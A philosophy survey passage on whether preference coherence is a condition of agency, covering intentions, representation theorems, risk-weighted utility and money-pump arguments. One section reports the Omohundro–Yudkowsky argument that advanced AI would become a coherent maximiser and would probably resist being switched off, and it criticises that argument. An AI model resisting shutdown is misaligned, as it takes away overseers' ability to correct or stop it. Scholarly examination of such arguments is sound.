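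This fits the phone call well. The point of an intention is to get something done, so an intention to tell your friend is defective if it never leads you to pick up the phone, just as a roof is defective if it lets in the rain. Similarly, if preferences are for guiding choices, then Mr. S.'s are defective, because whichever of the three posts he takes, he prefers another. They still guide his choice between any two posts well, just as a leaky roof may keep out most of the rain.

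The comparison also resolves a worry, which Ferrero mentions, that constitutivists can allow only for perfect agents, but it does so by separating two standards. Something is a house if it has walls and a roof, and a good house if it also keeps the rain out. Likewise, a person would need only a minimum of coherence to be an agent and much more to be a good one.

A thing's purpose connects the two standards. People build houses for shelter, but the purpose of preferences is much harder to state. If preferences are for guiding choice among any set of options, a cycle is a fault. But if they are for getting through life without too much effort, the preferences of Tversky's subjects worked fairly well, since their shortcut saved effort and rarely led them astray. Korsgaard would say that agents have to make themselves into unified selves, so cycles are faults because they divide the self. That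 is a substantial theory of agency, and a person can have circular preferences about jobs without seeming very divided. Swanepoel requires any constitutive account to leave room for people to break the norms, and she judges that Korsgaard's account fails her tests.

### When the conflict is plain

On Worsnip's account, people with incoherent attitudes are disposed to revise them once they are fully aware of them, but the phone call shows how they can still break the rule. You might intend to tell your friend and know that you would have to call, but never think about the two together because the call would be awkward. This failure is familiar, and it would be wrong to deny afterwards that you had intended to tell her. But suppose you announce that you intend to tell her, that calling today is the only way, and that you have no intention of calling. Worsnip says this would sound like a joke.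 We would conclude that you only *wished* to tell her, since part of what distinguishes an intention from a wish is that you can't keep an intention while openly refusing the only means of carrying it out.

He treats the philosopher's circular plans for Saturday in the same way, but Davidson's tenant is harder to explain that way, because he stated all three preferences and felt no need to change them. Worsnip discusses a similar objection about people who think some contradictions are true. Such a person might knowingly claim to believe both something and its negation. Worsnip replies that people can be wrong about their own attitudes, and that anyone who finds this person's beliefs easy to understand presumably doesn't think they are incoherent. By the same reasoning, either the tenant doesn't really have the three preferences or the cycle isn't incoherent.

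Worsnip also allows for a weaker kind of incoherence. People clearly can believe that they ought to do something, know that they don't intend to do it, and leave the conflict unresolved. He thinks they are still somewhat incoherent, because they are disposed to resolve the conflict, though weakly enough that something can block the disposition. He makes a stronger claim about means-end coherence and transitivity, but says that someone who treated them in the same way would still hold a version of his view. On that version, the tenant could have all three preferences and feel only slight pressure to change them, which seems about right.

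Worsnip therefore escapes the dilemma by making the *disposition* the condition of having the attitudes. An agent can't lack the disposition, but can still violate the requirement when the disposition isn't triggered or something blocks it. This also explains why pointing out someone's incoherence is useful. If a friend tells the philosopher that his preferences form a cycle, she makes the conflict plain to him, and he will tend to revise them even if she gives no argument that he should.

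Worsnip leaves open whether the agent *ought* to do this. He compares the requirements of coherence to those of Victorian etiquette, which are real in the sense that people can be mistaken about them, but don't by themselves give anyone a reason to comply. He says that incoherence makes a person harder to understand, and that this is a recognisable sense of "irrational". But a person can avoid the pressure to revise by not thinking about the conflict. Worsnip's example is Fabian, who believes he is extremely attractive to women. When Fabian reflects, he is inclined to admit that his evidence for this is lousy, so he goes for a drive with the stereo turned up until he stops thinking about it. We want to say that Fabian should face the evidence, but a disposition he can suppress by distracting himself doesn't give him a reason to.

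### No such thing as failing to intend the means

Finlay accepts that nobody can break the means-end requirement and concludes that it is a law of logic, not a norm. He argues that intending an end and intending the necessary means, whatever they may be, are both intending to act so as to bring the end about. They are two partial descriptions of one intention, so nobody can intend the end without intending the necessary means.

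So far this shows only that you intend to do *whatever is necessary*, not that you intend to make a phone call. Finlay fills the gap with an example. A man in a dark room wants to see the kitten on the floor so that he doesn't step on it. He believes that he has to turn on the light, and that this will startle the fish. He intends to turn on the light but not to startle the fish, though he believes one flick of the switch will do both. The difference is that an intention directs a person's thinking towards a target. If the switch didn't work, the man would look for another way to light the room, but not for another way to startle the fish. As long as he believes that light is necessary, his efforts to see the kitten will be efforts to get some light, and on Finlay's account that is what intending to get light consists of.

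Finlay then explains away the apparent violations. A smoker who is trying to quit can have another cigarette and still quit tomorrow, so he hasn't rejected a *necessary* means. If he had resolved never to smoke again from this moment, Finlay can't imagine him lighting up while still having that intention. He must have abandoned the intention, perhaps resolving instead that this cigarette will be his last. Similarly, the woman who flees the roller coaster no longer intends to ride it, though she may still wish she could.

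Worsnip accepts much of what motivates this argument but thinks it goes too far, because a person may have an intention and a belief without putting them together. Finlay could reply that someone who has lost sight of what her end requires is making a mistake in her thinking, not being practically irrational. He says something similar about people whose passions make them forget what they know. Both agree that nobody *knowingly* fails to intend a necessary means. They disagree about whether, in the first version of the phone call, you have a belief that conflicts with your lack of an intention. I think Worsnip has the stronger position if people keep beliefs they aren't using, as Cherniak's Smith did when he looked into the petrol tank.

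Finlay's argument works much less well for a preference cycle. He could argue that intending the means is part of intending the end because both are directed at the same result. But Mr. S.'s preferences for full over associate professor and for associate over assistant are not partial descriptions of a preference for full over assistant. Mr. S. compares the first two pairs by rank and the third by salary. We would need a different argument to show that such a cycle is impossible, and neither Davidson's analogy with length nor redescribing the options provides one.

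### Intentions, judges and a robot

All of this assumes that we know which attitudes an agent needs. Decision theorists use credences and utilities, but means-end coherence is about intentions. From the 1980s on, Michael Bratman argued that an intention is not just a combination of belief and desire. There is nothing wrong with wanting to spend Saturday in Bath and also wanting to spend it in Leeds, but you can't sensibly intend to do both if you believe that doing both is impossible. Bratman holds that intentions should be consistent with one another and with the agent's beliefs, means-end coherent, and fairly stable. People need intentions because they can't work everything out at the last minute, and because they have to coordinate with other people and with themselves at other times.

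Bratman's best-known example is an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. He tries to hit a target in each game but knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. He may well maximise his expected utility by aiming at both, since this improves his chances of hitting one. But if he *intended* to hit each target, his intentions would be inconsistent with his beliefs. Bratman concludes that the man doesn't intend to hit either target, though he is trying to hit both. An agent who never formed intentions could be coherent by the standards of decision theory without these norms applying to it. The norms are better seen as conditions of being an agent who plans, and a cat might be an agent of a simpler kind.

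Pauer-Studer asks for something more demanding than planning. She is responding to Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argue that organisations such as companies and courts can be agents. On their account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. A robot can meet these conditions, and so can a group, but only if it has a good way of combining its members' opinions. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. By law, he is liable if and only if he was obliged not to do something and did it.

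| | Had the obligation? | Did the act? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. List and Pettit suggest that the court could vote only on the first two questions and derive the verdict from the results, which would make the defendant liable, or vote only on the verdict, which would find him not liable.

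Pauer-Studer objects that neither procedure would make the court an agent. A robot's program settles how it turns its states into movements, whereas a court has to choose its procedure in light of what courts are for, which requires that it can already deliberate. She says the same about individuals. A hungry man who believes there is food in the café round the corner has a desire and a belief that would explain his going there. But an agent in the full sense can also ask whether he should go or instead cook something healthier at home. The robot can't ask this, and she thinks we attribute beliefs and desires to it only metaphorically.

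This is too quick as an objection to the robot's having beliefs. Cats and small children don't ask whether their desires are good reasons either, yet most of us think they want things. People also don't choose how their minds combine beliefs and desires, at least at first, and the founders of a court can choose its procedure for it, much as a programmer does for a robot. But Pauer-Studer is right that coherence produced by a program differs from coherence that someone maintains because she sees the need for it. Savage used transitivity as a norm when he noticed a circle in his own preferences and changed one of them, whereas a robot whose program rules out circular preferences satisfies transitivity without being guided by it.

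## Whether a person who can be modelled as a maximiser is one, from 2000

We can describe any person whose preferences obey Savage's axioms, or a robot whose program enforces them, as maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that either really maximises anything. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we could also represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic. If such descriptions can be false, someone with perfectly coherent preferences might still have incoherent beliefs.

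### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

Savage's theorem yields a single set of credences only if we assume that the person multiplies each credence by a utility and adds up the results. Zynda dropped that assumption in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, which appeared in 2000. He took someone whose preferences obey the axioms, so that she has a probability *p* for every proposition, and described her with a different belief function:

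*b*(A) = 9*p*(A) + 1

On this description, she believes impossible things to degree 1 and certain things to degree 10. The woman with the umbrella, whose credences were 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, now believes in rain to degree 6.4 and in no rain to degree 4.6. Besides being on a larger scale, her degrees of belief also break the addition law, because these two add up to 11 but she believes that it will either rain or not rain only to degree 10.

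To recover her preferences, we also have to change the decision rule. For each possible outcome, she subtracts 1 from her degree of belief and multiplies the result by the outcome's utility.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected utility | New beliefs and new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 | 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36 |

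Subtracting 1 from *b* leaves 9*p*, so the last column is always nine times the expected utility and the two rules rank every set of options alike. The old rule can rank options differently if it is used with the new degrees of belief. If being dry and free were worth 12, leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.8, still less than the 5 for taking it. But if she multiplied the new degrees of belief by the utilities, leaving it would score 55.2 and taking it 55.

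No choice the woman could make would show which description is correct. In the underdetermination Lewis worried about, every interpretation left Karl's attitudes coherent, but here one interpretation makes her beliefs violate the probability laws.

### Different beliefs or different units

An obvious reply is that *b* is just *p* in other units, as Fahrenheit is to Celsius. According to Meacham and Weisberg, Zynda accepts a strong form of this reply, on which the only real features of someone's beliefs are those shared by every belief function that fits her preferences. So the woman really does think rain more likely than no rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely. She can still be incoherent, because the comparative form of the probability laws applies to her.

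Meacham and Weisberg object that, on Zynda's view, we can't say that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another, or that one person is more confident than another. We seem to need such facts to explain behaviour. If you could stake a prize either on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, you would hardly have to think. You would take longer to choose between Bush's being an alien and Dick Cheney's being one, presumably because your degrees of belief in those two are so close.

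They also show how far a belief function can depart from the probability laws while keeping the same order. Theirs is

*f*(A) = 1 / (1 − *p*(A)) − 2

with an infinite value for anything certain. The woman's belief in rain becomes 0.5, her belief in no rain becomes about −0.33, and her belief in anything impossible becomes −1. They devised this function in response to the philosopher David Christensen, who had tried to use representation theorems to show that people *ought* to obey the probability laws. Christensen's premise was that anyone who is more confident of B than of A ought to prefer winning a prize if B happens to winning the same prize if A happens. Someone whose beliefs are given by *f* satisfies that premise perfectly, so it can't be what favours probabilities.

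However, if *p* and *f* are two scales for one state of mind, the strengths of her beliefs may still be real. Engineers can state a sound's power in watts or in decibels, and one sound can be a hundred times as powerful as another even though the two scales are not linearly related. We could likewise translate *f* into *p* and back, as long as we changed the decision rule to match. The two descriptions would be rivals only if degrees of belief did something besides guide choice, such as determine how surprised she would be by rain. In an undated draft, *realism and representations in decision theory*, Elliott tries to say when two representations of a person are equivalent. He notes that without an answer, it is unclear what even the usual probabilistic description commits us to.

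We would therefore do better to state the constitutive thesis in terms of comparisons, such as whether someone thinks Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Such comparisons don't depend on notation, whereas whether someone's degrees of belief add up to 1 may depend on how we choose to write them down.

### Holmes with Moriarty's mind

Meacham and Weisberg mainly argue against the view that representation theorems show what credences and utilities are. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would do it, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, a representation theorem assigns him the same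 credences and utilities as before, which are no longer the ones he has.

Someone could object that this case is impossible, because having Moriarty's credences and utilities partly consists in having preferences like his. Meacham and Weisberg agree that such a connection would rule out the case, but the theorem doesn't supply one, so they consider several ways of doing so.

The boldest view is that people's preferences really do obey the axioms, and that the probabilities and utilities derived from them describe people's actual beliefs and desires. On this view, what someone believes depends only on their preferences, though beliefs are also tied to perception, memory and emotion. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. The view also implies that people always maximise expected utility. Yet many shoppers will cross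 town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say that they get a special pleasure from a large percentage discount. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of what people want, utility becomes whatever is left of preference once we take out belief.

Meacham and Weisberg add that people violate the axioms. They cite Allais's problem as evidence against independence. Their evidence against transitivity comes from experiments in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. The evidence against independence is stronger, because Regenwetter and colleagues found little evidence of cycles when they tested for them. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that if everyone who has credences and utilities automatically maximises expected utility, there is no point in telling anyone to do it.

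A more cautious defender could say that people's preferences nearly satisfy the axioms, and that the numbers nearly describe them. Meacham and Weisberg reply that psychologists have other theories, no more complicated in kind, that fit people's choices better. For example, expected utility theory implies that how much people will stake on something rises in direct proportion to their confidence in it. The amount does rise with confidence, as we already knew, but experiments suggest that it doesn't rise in direct proportion. This is a good argument against using the theory as the best available psychology. It has less force against Davidson or Lewis, who wanted an interpretation to make sense of someone's actions as well as predict them. But they still have to explain why an interpreter should prefer a rational pattern that fits her subject less closely to a less rational one that fits better.

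Alternatively, the numbers might describe only what someone *would* believe and want if her preferences obeyed the axioms. Experiments can neither refute nor support this, because nobody has studied such a person. Meacham and Weisberg compare it to the claim that perfect utilitarians would be free of bodily desires. Perfect utilitarians might lack those desires, but they might instead have strong wills or be close friends with every sentient creature. Similarly, many psychologies could produce coherent preferences, including one that follows Zynda's rule. The claim also gives no information about the beliefs of actual people.

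The remaining option is to define "credence" and "utility" as whatever numbers the theorem produces. Anyone may introduce new terms, but people who violate the axioms then have no credences or utilities in the new sense, and we still need other words for what they believe and want. The new terms also fail as improved versions of the old ones. Rudolf Carnap held that an improved concept should be simple, precise, fruitful and similar to the original. The new terms are simple and precise, but they don't apply to most of the people whose beliefs we wanted to describe.

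The same gap affects advice. Jones expects to enjoy drinking a glass of old single malt whisky more than doing anything else with it, yet he pours it down the sink. A puritan who maximises expected utility could have the same preferences, so we can't criticise him for violating the axioms. Buchak distinguishes two readings of "maximise expected utility". It may mean that you should maximise the utilities you have, or only that there should be *some* utilities that you maximise. Obeying the axioms is equivalent only to the second. Jones satisfies the second but not the first, because he doesn't do what he expects to satisfy his desires best.

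### A monk who will not bet

In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences at all. He believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but he wouldn't care which way he bet on it. If such a monk is possible, then having beliefs can't consist in having certain preferences.

Savage's method gives no result for the monk, who violates the fifth axiom because he is indifferent among all things. We learn which of two events someone thinks more likely from which one he would rather have a prize depend on, and there is no prize the monk wants. His indifference isn't incoherent, since his ranking is complete and transitive. So the theorem excludes him, even though he has beliefs, for reasons that have nothing to do with coherence.

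The most promising reply comes from functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects. In *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, Elliott (2017) calls the view that credences can be characterised largely in terms of preferences *preference functionalism*. He stresses that it doesn't imply that beliefs are unreal or merely behaviour. He counts Cozic and Hill (2015) among its supporters. Their paper, *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*, treats "utility" and "subjective probability" as theoretical terms, and draws on philosophical accounts of how such terms get their meaning to assess whether representation theorems define them. Physicists, for example, learned what electrons are by working out what they do. A functionalist can likewise say that a credence is whatever state combines with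 desires to produce choices in the way the theory describes. A representation theorem then matters because it shows that this role is specific enough to pick something out.

This gives the functionalist an answer to the case of Holmes. If his brain is in a state that makes most people behave like Moriarty, he can have Moriarty's credences even though they have the wrong effects in him, just as Lewis's faulty calculator still stores the number. But if *everyone* in that state kept Irene Adler safe, nothing would make it a desire to harm her. Similarly, the monk's view of the mountains puts him in a state that would lead other people to bet on Everest, and would lead him to do so if he ever came to want something.

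The reply lets facts other than the person's own preferences count towards what he believes. Anyone who gives it therefore accepts Meacham and Weisberg's point about perception and emotion, and treats the theorem as one part of a larger account rather than as a definition. Elliott defended a role of this sort for such theorems in his thesis, *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality* (2015). The monk is also a better counterexample to a claim about belief than to one about agency. If he wants nothing, he never does anything for a reason, and the constitutive thesis could be true of agents even if some believers are not agents.

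Elliott points out another limit on what a functionalist can get from Savage's theorem. The theorem assigns credences only to events, which are sets of states, and the states don't include the person's own acts or their outcomes. So it gives the woman a credence in rain but none in the proposition that she will take her umbrella. Some philosophers welcome this, because they think nobody can have a credence about an act while deciding whether to do it. Elliott finds that implausible. If he is right, she could have credence 0.7 that she will take the umbrella and 0.7 that she won't, and still satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

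### An outcome for every refusal

So far we have assumed that we can tell whether someone's preferences obey the axioms. But whether they do depends on how we describe her options. Suppose we treat each post Mr. S. is offered as a different outcome depending on which other post he turned down to get it.

| Offer | What he takes | What he could have taken |
|---|---|---|
| Full or associate | full, having refused associate: 1 | associate, having refused full: 0 |
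| Associate or assistant | associate, having refused assistant: 1 | assistant, having refused associate: 0 |
| Assistant or full | assistant, having refused full: 1 | full, having refused assistant: 0 |

There are now six outcomes instead of three, and his choices always maximise utility. Each outcome appears in only one offer, so no choices between two posts could form a circle. The table would work equally well if he had chosen the other way every time, because the ones and zeros only record what he chose.

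John Broome's example of Maurice shows that redescribing outcomes is sometimes legitimate. Maurice really does mind staying at home instead of going mountaineering, because it would be cowardly. If we distinguish that from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, his ranking is consistent: home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then home instead of mountaineering. But he could never choose between the first and last of these, since each includes a different offer, so no choice can directly reveal his preference between them.

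Under the limit Broome set in *Weighing Goods* (1991), Maurice's two ways of staying at home count as different outcomes only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason to go up a mountain, the two are different outcomes and his preferences are coherent. If it isn't, rationality requires him to be indifferent between them, and his preferences are circular.

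This does bring in substantive norms, as Broome accepted. We can't tell whether Maurice obeys transitivity until we know what it is reasonable to care about. Broome used this against followers of Hume, who hold that reason requires consistency but doesn't determine what to want. If any difference may matter to someone, transitivity rules out nothing. Davidson could accept Broome's limit more easily, because his interpreter already relies on her own standards when she decides what makes sense. Lewis's interpreter does too when she refuses to attribute a basic craving for mud. But the limit makes transitivity an odd condition on agency, because two men could make the same choices for equally heartfelt reasons, one from a fear of cowardice and the other from a dislike of refusing offers that begin with "a", and only the first would have transitive preferences.

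A Humean might instead split outcomes only where the agent cares about the difference, and look for evidence of this outside the choices in question. If Maurice also volunteers for frightening jobs and is ashamed when he backs out of one, we have good reason to think that he cares about cowardice. We also have good reason to think that Mr. S. doesn't care which post he turned down if he says that he compares posts by rank unless the salaries are far apart. This limit relies on psychology instead of norms, and Mr. S.'s preferences are still circular under it. It can also go wrong where Broome's limit wouldn't, because someone may sincerely care about a difference that seems absurd to everyone else.

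### What Allais's subjects want

Redescribing the outcomes can also make Allais's choices fit expected utility theory. Perhaps the people who take the certain $2,400 dread winning nothing *after turning down a sure thing*. If so, we could count that as a separate and worse outcome.

Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), interprets these people without changing the outcomes. She gives everyone credences, utilities, and a function *r* that measures how much weight a person gives to a given chance of doing better. To value a gamble, we start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each successive improvement in utility, multiplied by *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. If *r*(*p*) is *p*, the result is expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is *p*², improvements count for less unless they are certain, so the person is cautious.

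Suppose a woman is saving for something that costs $2,500, and her utilities for $0, $2,400 and $2,500 are 0, 10 and 11. If her function is *p*², she values option 1 at 0 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.33² × 1, or about 9.91, because she has a 0.99 chance of getting at least $2,400 and a 0.33 chance of getting the last $100 as well.

| | Pays | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
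| Option 1 | $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66, nothing on ticket 1 | 10.23 | 9.91 |
| Option 2 | $2,400 on all 100 tickets | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Option 3 | $2,500 on 33 tickets | 3.63 | 1.20 |
| Option 4 | $2,400 on those 33 and ticket 1 | 3.40 | 1.16 |

She prefers option 2 to option 1 and option 3 to option 4, as many of Allais's subjects do. In both pairs, she weighs an extra $100 on 33 tickets, worth 0.33² × 1, or about 0.11, against the chance of winning on ticket 1. In the first pair, ticket 1 raises her chance of winning from 0.99 to 1, which is worth (1² − 0.99²) × 10, or about 0.20. In the second, it raises her chance from 0.33 to 0.34, which is worth about 0.07. No utilities could produce this pattern under the ordinary rule, which gives an extra winning ticket the same value however many others win.

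Buchak proved a representation theorem for this theory. The theorem uses weaker axioms than Savage's to derive credences, utilities and *r* from a person's preferences. Someone who violates independence can therefore have beliefs and desires as definite as anyone else's. But Buchak still assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, so her theorem gives Mr. S. no credences or utilities either.

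If the woman making Allais's choices maximises expected utility and dreads turning down a sure thing only to win nothing, that outcome must be worth less than −23 to her, since 10.23 − 0.01 × 23 is exactly 10. On her scale, it is more than twice as bad as winning $2,400 is good. To test whether this dread or caution about risk explains her choices, we could send the prize to a charity she cares about and never tell her the result. If she still chose the same way, dread of finding out that she had lost could hardly be the reason, but caution about risk still could be.

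We described the agent as having coherent credences and a cautious attitude to risk. Zynda's problem returns here, because we could instead treat the squared numbers as her degrees of belief, so that she believes to degree 0.11 that the winning ticket is one of the 33 and to degree 0.45 that it isn't. These break the probability laws, but with a suitable rule they produce the same choices. The first description is better because she would presumably tell us that 33 tickets out of 100 have a 33 per cent chance of winning, but then we are using more than her preferences to decide what she believes.

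### Credences for people who are often irrational

Elliott relaxes the assumptions further in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents* (2017). He objects that the standard theorems fit only highly idealised agents, whose credences are coherent and infinitely precise and who know every logical and mathematical truth. His theorem covers agents who have incoherent credences and make mistakes in logic. They need to maximise expected utility only when they choose among a limited class of gambles.

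A simplified case shows why this could be enough. Suppose that one of the students who misjudged Linda values simple gambles consistently. She is indifferent between 3 units of utility for certain and a ticket that pays 10 units if Linda is a feminist bank teller. She values a ticket that pays 10 units if Linda is a bank teller at only 2. By Ramsey's ratio, her credences are 0.3 and 0.2. They are incoherent, but each is a definite number that we measured separately.

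The method avoids an awkward feature of Savage's, which can't assign a person any credences if hers are at all incoherent. It also suggests why decision theorists often get useful results from people who aren't ideally rational, since these people may be fairly consistent about simple bets. *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) presents another theorem for the same purpose, which uses weak assumptions about rationality to define or measure the subjective probabilities of partly irrational agents.

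These results count against the strict version of the constitutive thesis, at least where its defenders rely on representation theorems, because someone's choices can reveal numerical credences without independence or the probability laws. The approximate version can accommodate the results more easily, since choices must still be somewhat orderly to reveal credences. If the student's sure amounts changed every time we asked, we would have no stable values to put into Ramsey's ratio. She might still have beliefs about Linda that are too vague or unstable to measure.

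### Coffee, and coffee on an unhurried morning

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, rejects an assumption all these theorists share, that the right preferences, if we could find them, would be the sort of thing people ordinarily mean by wanting something. When a woman drinks from a mug, we ordinarily explain this by saying that she wants coffee and believes there is coffee in the mug. That desire leaves out most of the circumstances. The preferences in a decision-theoretic model are for something much more specific, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate.

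The outcomes have to be this specific for the same reason that Maurice's did. Suppose the woman takes coffee over tea on Monday, but takes tea on Tuesday because her flatmate needs the last of the coffee. If the outcomes are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices are inconsistent. To avoid that, we have to include everything she cares about in each outcome. Ten circumstances that may or may not hold give 1,024 combinations and more than half a million pairs to compare. Thoma finds it implausible that people have a mental attitude to each of these, even when they act intentionally and for good reasons.

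Thoma therefore sides with the many economists who treat a preference as a redescription of choice. On their view, saying that the woman prefers one outcome to another means only that she does or would choose it. Decision theorists can then model a choice without saying whether it came from habit, impulse or careful thought, and they can apply the same model to rats and pigeons. Thoma thinks the theory can still help explain people's reasons. By modelling how the woman's choices vary with the circumstances, we can notice that she cares about her flatmate and then use that broader desire to explain what she did.

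If Thoma is right, violating the axioms shows much less about someone's mind than Davidson supposed. Mr. S. wants rank and money, and these ordinary desires, together with his rule for weighing them, explain each of his choices. The circle arises only when we try to turn those choices into a ranking of posts, and on Thoma's view that ranking was never among his desires.

Her opponents, called mentalists, believe that preferences are real states of mind. Daniel Hausman, for example, takes a preference to be a comparison of two options that accounts for everything the person considers relevant. Mentalists can reply that people have countless attitudes they have never thought about. Most people have long believed that 7,346 is greater than 12, though they have probably never considered it. The woman may similarly have half a million preferences about drinks if she is disposed to form each one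 from her broader desires when the question comes up. Christian List and Franz Dietrich would count these as mental states simply because they function as desires in explaining what she does.

Thoma can answer that the broader desires then provide the explanation. But a comparison can matter even when it doesn't lead to a choice. Suppose the woman decides that, all things considered, she would rather have tea today, and then finds that there isn't any. Her preference for tea helps explain why she is disappointed with her coffee, and seems to explain it better than the bare fact that she would have chosen tea. This supports mentalism more strongly for preferences that people have actually formed than for the other half a million.

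## Whether exploitation would force artificial agents into coherence, from 2008

Mr. S. loses $25 at every step of his circle, and one would expect a cleverer agent to stop the losses. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this a prediction about artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, developed it in essays from 2015 on. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington 2023) presents their argument that a system that violates the axioms of expected utility theory can end up giving away something it values for nothing. On this argument, a sufficiently advanced system would see this and have a reason to change, so it would come to act as an expected utility maximiser, whatever preferences it started with. This worries people because a maximiser could achieve less if it were switched off, so it would probably resist.

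In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine suggests that because agents with intransitive preferences lose money as Mr. S. does, competition may over time favour agents that we can model as maximising something, even if nobody designed them to. This version of the argument doesn't require the system to notice anything.

Both versions are predictions about what will happen to agents. They don't support the claim that coherence is a condition of being an agent, and they are hard to reconcile with the strict version of that claim. The argument assumes that agents can have incoherent preferences and lose things they value as a result. If incoherence left a system with no preferences, nobody could exploit it. Even if every advanced system did become coherent, coherence might still not be part of what makes something an agent, just as keeping accounts isn't part of what makes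 something a business, even if every surviving business does it.

### What the theorems leave out

People who give the argument often say that "coherence theorems" establish its first step. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose criticism Barrington cites, objected in 2023 that there are no such theorems. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker don't involve losses. Dutch book theorems do, but they apply to credences, and someone with flawless credences can still have circular preferences.

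The best candidate is the complete class theorem from statistics, which concerns policies for acting on what one observes. Suppose a policy has no alternative that would do at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Then, under certain conditions, that policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent can rank all the results and that the ranking is transitive.

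We need a money pump to show that an agent that breaks an axiom loses something, and money pumps depend on assumptions about how agents choose over time.

### Paying to be left alone

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tries to build a money pump for each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He wants to show that rationality requires the axioms, not to predict that exploitation would make artificial agents coherent, but that prediction depends on pumps at least as good as his. He holds each pump to a strict test, in which the victim must know every offer in advance and still pay for something he could have kept for free.

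The 1955 pump fails this test. Suppose Mr. S. starts as a full professor and knows that the department head will offer him the assistant post, then the associate post, and then the full professorship again for $25. He can see that he would accept the last offer, so accepting the associate post would leave him where he began but $25 poorer. He would rather remain an assistant professor. He therefore takes the first trade and refuses the second, which leaves him in a post he prefers to his original one.

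Gustafsson's solution is to ask for the money first. The department head tells Mr. S. that he can pay $25 now to end the matter and remain a full professor. If he refuses, he will get a chance to switch to the associate post, and if he refuses that too, a chance to switch to the assistant post. Mr. S. works backwards from the last offer, where he would become an assistant professor because he prefers that to being a full professor. At the second offer, he would therefore be choosing between associate and assistant, and would take associate. So the first offer is a choice between being an associate professor and being a full professor with $25 less. As long as $25 doesn't outweigh the prestige, he pays to keep the post he already has, even though he foresees how he would respond to each later offer.

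This pump needs no other axiom, but several of the others do.

| Condition | A violation | Other axioms the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | Mr. S. and his three posts | none |
| Completeness | neither preferring one of two options nor being indifferent | none |
| Transitivity | being indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but preferring C to A | completeness |
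| Independence | reversing a preference when both options are diluted with the same third one | completeness, transitivity |
| Continuity | refusing any risk of death, however small, for a second candy bar | completeness, transitivity, independence |

The argument for transitivity shows why completeness has to be established first. A woman can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but she can tell three from one and prefers three. She is indifferent between neighbouring cups, so she has no cycle of strict preferences to exploit. To create one, we keep one lump free but charge her a cent for two and two cents for three. She now prefers one lump to two, and two to three, because each pair tastes the same and the smaller amount is cheaper. But she still prefers three lumps for two cents to one free lump, because she can taste the difference.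 We can now exploit her as we did Mr. S. This works because a cent is enough to break her indifference. If she had been unable to rank the neighbouring cups, a cent might have made no difference.

For independence, Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds the one-in-three chance as a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss that decides whether she wins $3 million. If she reaches the toss, an exploiter will offer her a certain $1 million instead, and she knows she would accept. Waiting therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than the chance she holds, so she pays a small fee now to avoid getting the offer. She could have kept the same chance for free by waiting and then refusing the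 $1 million.

This pump doesn't assume completeness either. Gustafsson assumes completeness and transitivity only when he extends it to the stronger form of independence that expected utility theory needs. He also has a pump for the choices Allais described. He concedes that his argument for continuity is only close to a money pump. The woman who would accept no risk of death for a candy bar would pay a fixed sum to remove any such risk, however small, so the exploiter almost certainly gets her money for nothing.

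### An orchestra and a hospital

*An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann on completeness: "we find it hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

Suppose a woman has a job in an orchestra (A). She could have the same job for $500 a year less (A−), or a job as a nurse (B). She prefers A to A−, but she can't rank B against either. If she were indifferent between nursing and the orchestra, losing $500 would be enough to make her choose nursing. The loss isn't enough, so she has what Gustafsson calls a preferential gap.

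We can describe someone like this with several utility functions instead of one, and say that she prefers one option to another only when every function ranks the first higher.

| | A: orchestra | A−: orchestra, $500 less | B: nursing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities if music matters more | 10 | 9 | 5 |
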